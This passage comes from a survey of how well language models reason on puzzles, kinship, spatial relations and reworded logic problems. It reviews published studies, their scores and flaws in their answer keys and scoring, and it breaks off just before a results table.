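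Errors in the answer key may be part of the reason. In the paper's description of how the program builds its problems, "p or q" implies p, but the correct rule is that p implies "p or q". If the program contains the same mistake, some answers in the key are wrong. The results contain at least one other error. In one condition, 7.2% of Grok 4 Fast's lists are counted as exactly right even though none of its replies were readable. Until someone checks the key with a solver, the 34% is weak evidence about GPT-5's reasoning.

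### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known claim that reasoning models break down on larger problems came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

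Another puzzle was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The remaining puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. As puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, even though most were well within their token limits. Putting the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

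In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. One of the reply's objections is plainly correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so the models were bound to fail those puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the unsolvable puzzles, but pointed out that the models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

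Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, yet most models failed before nine. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that they stopped before reaching the limit, citing one that wrote it was stopping to avoid making its answer too long. Stopping early may explain some failures, but it would not produce a wrong move, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

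A small, constant error rate could still produce early mistakes. If a model got 2% of its moves wrong, half of its attempts would fail within the first 34 moves. But a constant rate does not fit all the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Its accuracy per move seems to have fallen as the puzzle grew. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found the same pattern on other tasks.

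In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, which is good evidence that output limits were not the main problem.

In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take nearly 200 crossings, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzles are easy because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. This supports Lawsen's further objection that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

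Newer models also show sudden drops in accuracy. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size. They argue that a model carrying out a real algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden drop suggests pattern matching.

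The Tower of Hanoi is a counterexample to that argument, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that followed the right algorithm and got 99.9% of moves right would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with 12. A sudden drop in success therefore shows that a model is unreliable over many steps, but doesn't show that it lacks the right algorithm.

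### What newer models do, with and without code

Newer models do better on some of these puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds on block-stacking problems, and that the length of its reasoning grows in proportion to the number of steps. The Apple study, by contrast, had found that models wrote less as problems became too hard for them.

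Recent models still fail at long calculations when they have to do all the work in text. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested this with a hidden formula that turns a row of ones and zeros into a single one or zero. The formula has many terms, and its output is one if an odd number of them are true. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 examples, and must identify the next term from 220 possibilities. It has to work out what every known term contributes to every example, which can mean about 4,000 small checks when 127 terms are known.

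Koplow and colleagues gave OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 this task with and without the ability to run code. These are the numbers of correct answers:

| Known terms | Sol, no code | Opus, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

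Four of Sol's six failures with code were server errors. In a further experiment, Koplow and colleagues let two small Qwen models solve one step with code, then stopped them from running any more. Both models scored below 1% on the next step, even though the working program was still in the conversation, because they could not reliably carry out its method without running code.

Code had a similar effect on the Tower of Hanoi. When Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that this doesn't show whether the models can reason, since standard programs for the puzzle are probably in the training data. They compare writing such a program to using software in an integration exam. The reply is persuasive for a textbook puzzle but less so for Koplow and colleagues' formulas,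 which are random, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

Whether to allow code depends on what a test is meant to measure. Without code, a long problem mostly tests whether a model can carry out thousands of simple steps without a mistake, which is a real ability but a different one from finding a difficult argument. Koplow and colleagues themselves cite reported solutions to open problems, such as OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, as a sign that models have some ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

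If a model can run code, the main difficulty is stating the problem correctly. ProloNg would become trivial, because its problems are already Prolog programs and an ordinary interpreter solves the largest in about half a second. The model would still have to translate a problem written in everyday prose, and a longer problem gives it more chances to leave out a fact or misread a rule.

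## Can models reason about kinship, order and space?

If Julia is Ben's sister and Ben is Eric's father, then Julia is Eric's aunt. Relation composition is working out how A relates to C from how A relates to B and B to C. Reasoning models do it well along a single chain of relations, even a fairly long one. They have done much worse when they must combine several chains or use a fact outside the chain, although this evidence comes from models released in 2025.

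### How relations combine

Some pairs of relations determine a third. A parent's sister is always an aunt, and if Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cal, Ann is older than Cal. Other pairs leave several possibilities. If Ann and Cal are both older than Ben, we can't tell which of them is older.

Regions in space often leave several possibilities. A standard system called RCC-8 has eight relations between two regions, A and C:

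- A and C are apart.
- A and C touch from outside.
- A and C partly overlap.
- A and C are equal.
- A lies inside C and touches its edge.
- A lies inside C without touching its edge.
- C lies inside A and touches its edge.
- C lies inside A without touching its edge.

Suppose that A touches B from outside and B partly overlaps C. A can't equal C or contain it, because A would then overlap B. The other five relations remain possible. A composition table lists the possibilities for every pair of relations, so the table for RCC-8, which has eight relations, has 64 entries.

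Information about another region, D, can narrow the list. Suppose that D lies inside A and partly overlaps C. A must then share some area with C, but A can't equal C or lie inside it, because part of D is outside C. So either A partly overlaps C or C lies inside A. The paths through B and D each leave more than one possibility, but partial overlap is the only relation that both allow, so A must partly overlap C.

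When every rule yields a single conclusion, a solver can write down one new fact at a time, which suits a chain of thought. With several paths, the solver must keep a list of possibilities for each path and find what the lists have in common.

### Directions on a grid

*StepGame* (2022) tests reasoning about chains of directions. Its stories give the positions of objects relative to one another, using eight directions and "overlap", and the questions take one to ten steps to answer. In one problem, O is to the upper right of E, Q is to the right of O, Q is to the upper left of M, and W is to the lower right of M. To find where W is relative to E, we can put E at (0, 0) on a grid. O is then at (1, 1), Q at (2, 1), M at (3, 0) and W at (4, −1), so W is to the lower right of E.

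This answer depends on StepGame's convention that each direction has a fixed angle and distance, which *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024) explains. Going by the sentences alone, O could be so far above E that W would be above E too.

StepGame also contained mistakes. In *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Hogg and Cohn found errors in 14 of its 214 sentence templates, and 54% of the ten-step problems without distracting facts included a faulty sentence. After they corrected or removed these sentences, GPT-4 solved every one-step problem but only 70% of two-step problems and 25% of ten-step problems, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

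Li and colleagues then raised GPT-4's ten-step score to 65% with a prompt that made it find the next link, restate it simply and calculate coordinates. When GPT-4 searched for a chain of links first, trying alternatives as it went, it scored 95%. Each score comes from only 20 problems, but an improvement from 5 correct answers to 19 is too large to be luck.

Some of the improvement may have come from the coordinates, which gave GPT-4 the fixed distances. The further rise from 13 correct answers to 19 suggests that GPT-4 also had trouble finding the right chain. An older OpenAI model translated the sentences well enough for a solver to get 998 of 1,000 problems right, so reading them was not the main problem.

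### Family stories and newer models

*CLUTRR* (2019) is the best-known kinship benchmark. Crowd workers wrote its stories, which link two people through a chain of two to ten stated relations. Each of its rules for combining relations gives only one conclusion, sometimes by convention when others are possible. For example, one rule treats a child's grandparent as one's own parent, although that person could be a parent-in-law.

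In *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues (2024) tested several models on both benchmarks and later added GPT-5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no solved examples.

| Model | StepGame, 3 steps | StepGame, 10 steps | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.0 | 17.0 | 31.2 |
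| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.0 | 32.8 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o | 68.6 | 37.7 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 44.7 | 27.5 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 89.1 | 81.4 | 73.2 |

Unlike the LogicSkills results, the GPT-5 scores compare the same model with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 27.5% to 81.4% on ten-step StepGame problems and from 28.6% to 73.2% on CLUTRR. With reasoning at the minimal setting, providing solved examples with written steps raised the two scores to 60.5% and 55.2%.

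GPT-5's score on StepGame may be close to the highest the data allow. When the model only translated the ten-step problems and a solver did the reasoning, the score was 88.1%. On CLUTRR, the best method that used a solver scored 72.3%, slightly less than GPT-5 alone. Zhang and colleagues found wrong and incomplete labels in their datasets, which could explain some of the remaining errors.

But CLUTRR's answer key is largely consistent with the benchmark's rules. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a small trained component that received each story's relations as a graph instead of prose. It missed only nine stories, and CLUTRR's rules lead to two answers in all nine. Many of the errors on the prose version therefore probably come from unclear or inaccurate stories, or from conventions that a model can't learn without training on CLUTRR.

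The same paper says frontier reasoning models do better than its own system on the prose stories. It also cites a method using GPT-5.4 that solved 75% of a sample of stories with eight to ten relations. For spatial problems, *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) describes GPT-5.1's text-only reasoning as strong on SpaRTUN, a benchmark with more varied relations than StepGame.

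### Whole family trees

In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models about everyone in a family at once. They listed the parents and children in families of 10, 20 or 40 people and asked for a grid showing, for example, who was whose grandson. They scored the grids with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrongly added relationships.

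In families of 20 people, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.92 on questions about grandsons and 0.83 on questions about aunts. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are not reasoning models, scored almost zero on both. In families of 40, all three models scored zero on both.

Those zeros are weak evidence about kinship reasoning. A grid for 40 people has 1,600 cells, and So and colleagues gave zero to replies that stopped early or had incomplete grids. R1 scored 0.89 when it only had to identify which of the 40 people had a sister, a task that needs 40 entries.

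R1 also scored below 0.4 on paternal great-aunts, even in families of 10. According to So and colleagues, this is because the relation is complex, but their definition may be partly responsible. That definition counts the sisters of either grandfather, including the mother's father, whereas "paternal" normally means on the father's side. Their sample prompt, which is about grandsons, doesn't define the relation it asks for. If the great-aunt prompt didn't either, a model that used the ordinary meaning would have lost marks.

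### Problems with several paths

In StepGame and CLUTRR, a single path is enough to find the answer. *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert, 2025) tested problems in which a model may need to combine several paths. Some used the eight spatial relations of RCC-8, and others used 13 relations between periods of time, such as "A ends exactly when B starts". The prompt included the whole composition table, with numbers standing for the relations. Every problem had one correct answer, so guessing would score 12.5% on the spatial problems and 7.7% on those about time.

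The table gives the percentage of correct answers from OpenAI's o3-mini, the strongest model they tested without extra training.

| Steps in each path | Paths | Space | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 68 | 56 |
| 8 | 3 | 56 | 34 |
| 8 | 4 | 44 | 36 |
| 9 | 1 | 90 | 78 |
| 9 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| 9 | 3 | 30 | 30 |

Each score comes from only 50 problems. On nine-step spatial problems, correct answers fell from 45 with one path to 15 with three, a drop far too large to be chance. The difference between two and three paths is less certain.

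The extra steps explain only part of the fall. If o3-mini handled each of three paths as reliably as it handled a single one, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right 73% of the time. The individual paths are probably harder too. A single path must determine the answer by itself, so its lists of possibilities tend to stay short, whereas each of several paths may leave a longer list for the model to keep track of and compare with the others.

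Khalid and colleagues infer that models sometimes use a shortcut. If a path from A to C has at most one relation other than "equals", that path alone gives the answer, and the model can ignore the others. For example, if A equals D, D equals E, and E lies inside C, then A lies inside C. A Qwen model that they trained on shorter problems seems to have learned this shortcut or something similar. On nine-step spatial problems with two paths, it got all 10 right when the answer was "equal", but none of the 17 in which A lay inside C without touching its edge.

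The evidence that o3-mini used the shortcut is weaker, and the paper is inconsistent about it. One passage says o3-mini did not exploit insights of this kind, while another says all the reasoning models used easy paths when they noticed them. The models did better on problems that had an easy path, but so would a model that worked through every relation, because composing a relation with "equals" leaves it unchanged. The shortcut is valid reasoning, though it only helps with problems that have an easy path.

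Models may also fail because they overlook paths. In the written reasoning of two smaller models, the share of paths they found fell steeply as the number of paths grew. The researchers saw similar behaviour in o3-mini, but they could read only summaries of its reasoning because OpenAI hides the full text. They warned that newer models could soon make their conclusions obsolete.

### Facts outside the path

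Sometimes the relations along a path between two entities are not enough to work out how they are related. Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, built the NoRA benchmark to test such cases. In one of their examples, John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and is a schoolmate of Eve. Under NoRA's rules, schoolmates are underage and underage children live in the same place as their parents, so Mary lives in Rome. The path from Mary to Rome goes through John, but the conclusion also depends on his being a schoolmate of Eve, who is not on that path.

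Das and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 all the rules and two solved examples. It was almost always right when it needed no facts outside the path. When it needed three such facts, it solved none of the problems with a reasoning depth of seven. It did slightly better on some deeper problems, which the researchers attribute to shortcuts.

Some of NoRA's rules are odd. Under one of them, colleagues live in the same place, which many readers would reject. A model may be less likely to apply such rules, and this could explain part of the drop if problems with more outside facts rely on them more often.

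*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on algebra, biology and chemistry problems that vary in relational complexity, which is the number of independent things a solver must consider together to apply a relation. By this measure, a long chain of family relations is still simple because a solver can combine two links at a time.

All three models did worse as relational complexity increased. In one type of problem, they had to choose the missing number in an array from eight options. They were right about 90% of the time or more when each number was the previous one plus a fixed amount, but about 12% of the time, no better than guessing, when each number depended on six neighbours. In a biology task, they had to identify organisms that had independently evolved the same sequence pattern. Their average score fell from 35% with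 four such organisms to 1% with 25.

Both results have other possible explanations. In the array problems, the models also had to discover the rule, which is induction. They did better on two of the harder rules when the arrays were larger and so contained more examples, which suggests that finding the rule was part of the difficulty. In the biology task, an answer counted only if it named exactly the right organisms. A model that identified each organism correctly 77% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole answer right 35% of the time when there were four organisms, but almost never when there were 25. The paper reports that raising the output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens helped very little, but even the higher limit restricts how long a chain of thought can be.

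### Ordinary words and invented ones

A problem's wording can matter as much as its structure. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) generated 500 family graphs and wrote each problem in two ways. For example, one version says that Ben is a parent of Eric and that Julia and Ben are siblings. The other explains that nuk means "is a parent of" and wug means "are siblings", then gives the same facts as "nuk (Ben,Eric)" and "wug (Julia,Ben)". Both versions state each person's sex and ask how Julia is related to Eric, who is her nephew, so the answer is "aunt".

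The table gives the percentage of correct answers when models had to reply without written steps and when they had a nominal budget of 512 tokens for reasoning.

| Model | Ordinary words, no steps | Invented words, no steps | Ordinary words, with reasoning | Invented words, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
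| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

Without written steps, invented words lowered scores by 5.4 to 35.6 points. The gap almost disappeared when the models had enough room to reason. With a reasoning budget of only 32 tokens, all four models did worse on the invented words than with the reasoning channel switched off. The budget may have run out before they finished working.

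Each problem appears in both versions, so differences in the families, questions or answers can't explain the gap. Gemma 4 26B solved 135 problems in ordinary words but not in invented words, and two the other way around. In one problem, Adam and Kevin are married and Iris is Kevin's parent, so Adam is Iris's son-in-law. All four models got this right in ordinary words, but with invented words three answered "husband" and one answered "brother-in-law".

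The two versions still differ in more than vocabulary. The invented version is longer because it includes definitions. It also uses symbolic notation and may present the facts in a different order. A third version with ordinary words in the same notation, such as "parent (Ben,Eric)", would help show how much of the gap comes from the invented words.

The form of the answer also affected the scores, because Pashby counted any reply other than a permitted kinship term as wrong. Qwen3.8-27B gave a permitted term for 394 of the ordinary problems but only 253 of the invented ones. Among those permitted answers, 82.0% were correct on the ordinary problems and 57.3% on the invented ones, still a gap of about 25 points, though the two percentages cover different sets of problems. For Qwen3.8-Max, most of the gap came from the 66 problems about great-aunts and great-uncles. Without them, the gap was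 1.4 points, which could be chance.

In a follow-up with harder graphs, Pashby listed the 15 permitted answers in the prompt. This reduced Gemma 4 31B's gap between ordinary and invented words from 35.6 points to 4.0, and Qwen3.8-27B did better with invented words. The gap therefore depends heavily on the prompt and doesn't show that these models can't reason with invented words.

Rabern and colleagues found that nonsense words made almost no difference in LogicSkills. This is compatible with Pashby's result because LogicSkills problems depend only on logical form, so a model doesn't need to know what the nonsense words mean. In Pashby's problems, the model has to remember what each word means and then find the English name for the combined relation.

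### How models store relations

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) looked inside models solving much smaller problems. They gave 11 models with downloadable weights two relations among three people or things, then asked about a relation that followed from them. The 14 kinds of problem included family trees and comparisons of age. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could usually infer the unstated relation without writing out any steps, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. This fits Pashby's results, since the relations were still expressed in familiar words.

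The researchers then combined internal states from different prompts to see how the models stored this information. In one prompt, Beth is Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. In another, Eve is Daisy's daughter and Fiona's mother. The researchers replaced the model's internal state at the first mention of Beth with its state at the matching mention of Eve. The model then answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. It had stored Beth's place in the family separately from her name.

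Another experiment tested when the models combine relations. A model could work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter as it reads, or store the two mother–daughter links and combine them only when asked. Qin and colleagues wrote a second prompt in which Beth is Alice's mother instead of her daughter, which makes Carol Alice's sister. They then transferred the internal states for "Beth has daughter Carol" from this prompt to the original one. If the model had already worked out the relation between Carol and Alice, the transferred states should have made it answer "sister". It generally still treated Carol as the granddaughter, which suggests that it combined the links when asked, though there were exceptions, most clearly in family trees.

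If models combine stored links only when a question requires it, they must combine more of them to answer a question about a longer chain. Qin and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may help by giving a model more capacity to do this. That would fit the gains Zhang and Pashby found, but Qin's experiments covered only three entities at a time and did not test models as they wrote out their reasoning.

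## Do the scores survive rewording?

In Pashby's kinship problems, invented words lowered scores, but the gap almost disappeared once the models had room to reason. Other researchers who reworded logic problems found anything from almost no effect to a loss of more than 50 points. The results vary partly because the researchers count very different changes as rewording, from a new name to a new task. Strong models lose little from superficial changes and more when the new version takes extra work to solve. Ambiguous sentences, strict scoring and doubtful answer keys may explain part of the largest losses.

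### Five kinds of rewording

Suppose the premises of a problem are "If Ann is home, the light is on" and "Ann is home", and the question is whether the light is on. A researcher could change this problem in at least five ways.

| Change | Example | What a drop in accuracy can show |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Whenever Ann is home, the light is on" | Reliance on familiar phrases |
| New names or numbers | Bob and a radio replace Ann and the light | Memorised items, or reliance on the subject matter |
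| Reordered premises | "Ann is home" comes first | Trouble finding the premise that a step needs |
| Logically equivalent form | "Ann is not home, or the light is on" | Trouble with "not" and "or", or an ambiguous sentence |
| New form of question | "Which of these statements are true?" | Trouble with the new task |

A paraphrase or a new name should make no difference to a model that works from the premises. New numbers can change the correct answer, and when they do, a model that repeats a memorised answer will be wrong. An equivalent form keeps the same answer but can add a step. For example, "If Ann is home, the light is on" can be rewritten as "Ann is not home, or the light is on", but the reader then has to rule out the first half of the sentence before concluding that the light is on. A new form of question may also be harder, in which case a lower score doesn't show that the model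 answered the old one without reasoning.

Researchers often blame contamination when a superficial change lowers scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that such changes lowered six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by an average of 7.0 points overall and 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper links the biggest drops to heavy contamination. But it also finds the most contamination in science and mathematics and the least in the humanities, so contamination doesn't explain the drops very well.

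In *Disentangling Logic*, Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2025) varied the content of logic problems by filling generated templates with either bare letters or sentences from twelve subject areas, such as health and philosophy. The strongest models, up to GPT-4o, tended to do better with the letters, while smaller ones relied on familiar content. Among the subjects, problems about people were the easiest overall, and those about mathematics and philosophy were the hardest.

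### How often do answers change without any rewording?

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently the second time. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each true-or-false question right, about 18% of its answers will change between two runs on identical text (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), while its expected accuracy stays at 90%. So if a researcher rewords the questions and 18% of the answers change, the rewording may have had no effect.

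A study that counts changed answers should therefore run the original wording twice, to measure how often answers change without rewording. Ideally it would also run the new wording twice, because the model's answers will probably be less consistent if that version is harder for it.

Another option is to make the model always pick the most probable word. This removes most of the randomness, but if two answers are almost equally probable, a trivial edit can still change which one the model gives.

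### Premises in a different order

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, gave models rules such as "If fum, then wozz" and facts such as "Alice is duve", and asked them to prove a conclusion, such as "Alice is wozz". Every conclusion was provable. Each problem came with its rules in the order the proof uses them, in reverse order, and in three partly or fully shuffled orders. The researchers set the models to pick the most probable next word, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole proof was valid.

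The table shows the percentage of correct proofs on 200 problems that needed 12 rules and had no distracting ones.

| Model | Proof order | Shuffled orders | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 to 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 59.5 to 74.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.0 | 0.5 to 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |

Order seems to have mattered because the models tended to take the rules in the order given. When the next rule did not apply yet, they often made up the missing fact and carried on. PaLM 2-L invented facts in 8.5% of its answers when the rules were in proof order and in 30% when they were reversed. Adding distracting rules made the effect of order larger.

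Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in school mathematics. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses ten bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The correct answer is 240 bills. When the sentence about the lost bills came last, all four models got the problem wrong, even though the sentence still said he lost them on the way home. A sample answer subtracts the ten bills at the end and gives 290.

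On 220 problems of this kind, reordering lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score from 94.1% to 85.0%. The usual effect is probably smaller, because a program helped the people rewriting the problems by trying different orders until it found one that made a model fail.

None of these four was a reasoning model. A reasoning model can reread the premises as often as needed, so premise order probably matters less in 2026. o3's success at building countermodels, which must satisfy every premise at once, supports this indirectly, though LogicSkills did not vary the order.

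### Memorised puzzles

A researcher can test whether a model has memorised a puzzle by changing a detail that alters the answer. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, and her claim that he is a knave would be true, which is impossible. So Bob is a knave, and Ann, who said so, is a knight.

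Suppose Bob instead says that exactly one of them is a knight. If he were a knave, Ann's claim would be true and she would be a knight. Bob's claim would then be true as well, which is impossible for a knave. So Bob is a knight and Ann is a knave. A model that had memorised the first puzzle would get both people wrong.

Xie and colleagues generated puzzles with two to eight people and made six variants of each. Two variants changed the answer by changing a claim or part of one. The others used unusual names, renamed the two roles, reordered the claims, or swapped the roles so that knights lie. They then calculated a memorisation score, the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original version but not in the changed one. If a model solves 90 of 100 originals and only 40 of those after the change, its score is 50%.

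An unreliable reasoner will also score above zero. A model that has a 50% chance of solving any puzzle would solve half the originals and fail half of those after the change, for a score of 25%. That is the most random errors can produce if the two versions are equally hard for the model.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. The memorisation scores reached about 50% on training puzzles with eight people, so the models must have done better on puzzles they had already seen.

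Changing the puzzle itself generally lowered accuracy more than changing its wording. The exception was swapping the roles so that knights lie, which brought accuracy close to zero. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models kept assuming knights are truthful. That would be a failure to follow an unusual definition, which is a different problem from memorising answers.

The models also learned something general from the same training. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no explanations, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Random guessing would solve 1 in 256. A model that has memorised its training puzzles may therefore still be able to solve others.

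Without special training, the best ordinary models solved at most 70% of two-person puzzles and 11% of eight-person puzzles. The reasoning model o1 solved 86% of puzzles with eight people and 67% of those with eighteen. Memorisation probably doesn't explain o1's scores, because there are about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles of this kind.

### Rules in a logically equivalent form

The most direct recent test of equivalent wording came out in October 2026. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, generated problems with "if" rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or uncertain. They then rewrote the rules in three ways, leaving the facts and the question alone:

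- "If A then B" became "not A, or B".
- A condition gained two negations that cancel out.
- "A or B" became "not both not A and not B".

Liu and colleagues tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B on a mixed version of the problems, which used one of these rewrites at each step. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points, and the models changed between 21.1% and 37.5% of their answers. Explaining the equivalences in the prompt hardly helped. Gemini's score rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

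Unlike many such studies, this one measured a baseline, which is how often a model's answers change when the original text is simply repeated. Liu and colleagues report that rewriting the problems raised the share of changed answers about 20 percentage points above that baseline. For the model that changed 37.5% of its answers, this implies a baseline of about 17%, so nearly half of its changes would have happened without the rewriting. For Qwen the baseline was only 2.6%. But the researchers measured the baseline on the original wording, and the models may well be less consistent on the rewritten problems, which are harder for them.

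Liu and colleagues argue that extra difficulty is not the main cause. They compared o3's answers on the mixed version and the "not A, or B" version, and found that 12.5% went from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. But both versions are rewritten, so if they are about equally hard, these changes would nearly cancel out even if rewriting had made both harder than the original. Accuracy fell between the original and the mixed version, so more answers must have gone from right to wrong than the other way. Still, o3 missed different problems in the two rewritten versions, which suggests that the particular wording matters as well as the general difficulty.

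#### Does the English mean what the formula means?

One of the problems is about Aurora, who studies cinema and does not collect videodisks. Anyone who watches classics or studies cinema can appreciate film history. If Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history, she contributes to film preservation. Because she studies cinema, she appreciates film history and therefore contributes to film preservation.

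In its "not A, or B" form, the last rule is ¬(V ∨ H) ∨ P, where V stands for collecting videodisks, H for appreciating film history and P for contributing to film preservation. Since H is true, ¬(V ∨ H) is false, so P must be true, which is the same conclusion as before.

The English version is less clear. It begins "It is not the case that Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history" and continues, after a comma, "or she contributes to film preservation". Readers could take this in at least three ways:

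| What "it is not the case" covers | Formula | Does Aurora contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting or appreciating | ¬(V ∨ H) ∨ P | Yes |
| Only collecting | ¬V ∨ H ∨ P | Uncertain |
| The whole sentence | ¬(V ∨ H ∨ P) | No |

On the second reading, the rule is already true because Aurora doesn't collect videodisks, so nothing follows from it about film preservation. The comma favours the first reading, but a careful reader could still be unsure. "Or" is also ambiguous, because people sometimes use it to mean "one or the other, but not both". Liu and colleagues don't report checking whether human readers understand the rewritten rules as intended.

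The scope of "not" is clear when the condition is simple, as in "Aurora does not study cinema, or she appreciates film history", though that sentence is stilted. The scope is harder to tell when "not" is put in front of a condition that already contains "or".

Ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Liu and colleagues also trained small models on the "if" problems and tested them on each rewrite separately. Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 70.2% on the original wording, 60.8% on "not A, or B", 61.2% on double negation and 60.0% on "not both not A and not B". If ambiguity were the main problem, "not A, or B" should have lowered the score much more than "not both not A and not B", which is awkward but fairly clear.

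The researchers also tried to make the models more consistent by giving them a representation of each problem's logical structure that is the same for all equivalent versions. For the same Llama model, this cut the share of changed answers on mixed problems from 37.1% to 16.6%, but raised accuracy only from 62.7% to 66.8%. Much of the improvement in consistency therefore did not produce more correct answers.

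### Options turned into compound statements

Scores drop much more with LogiHard, a method for making multiple-choice questions harder. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to exam questions in English and Chinese. The four original options become statements I to IV, and the new options are built from them, such as "only I", "II or IV" and "not III". The test-taker must select every option that is true.

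In one question, each of five cars, A to E, has to stay off the road on a different weekday. E's day is Thursday, and B's was yesterday. E can go out tomorrow, and A and C can both go out today and on the next three days. The test-taker has to work out what day it is:

- Yesterday was a weekday other than Thursday, so today is Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday or Saturday.
- It isn't Wednesday, because E can go out tomorrow.
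- If it were Tuesday, A and C would both need Monday, which would be B's day.
- If it were Saturday, B's day would be Friday, and A and C would have to share Wednesday.

So today is Thursday, and B's day is Wednesday. Statement I (today is Thursday) is true, and statements II (today is Saturday), III (A's day is Wednesday) and IV (C's day is Friday) are false. The correct new options are therefore "only I", "not III" and "not IV". Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the day and wrote that "not III" and "not IV" were true, but it selected "only I" alone and got no credit.

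The table shows results for seven of the twelve models, as percentages of questions answered correctly. The first two columns cover the full collection of 6,235 questions, and the other two cover a harder selection.

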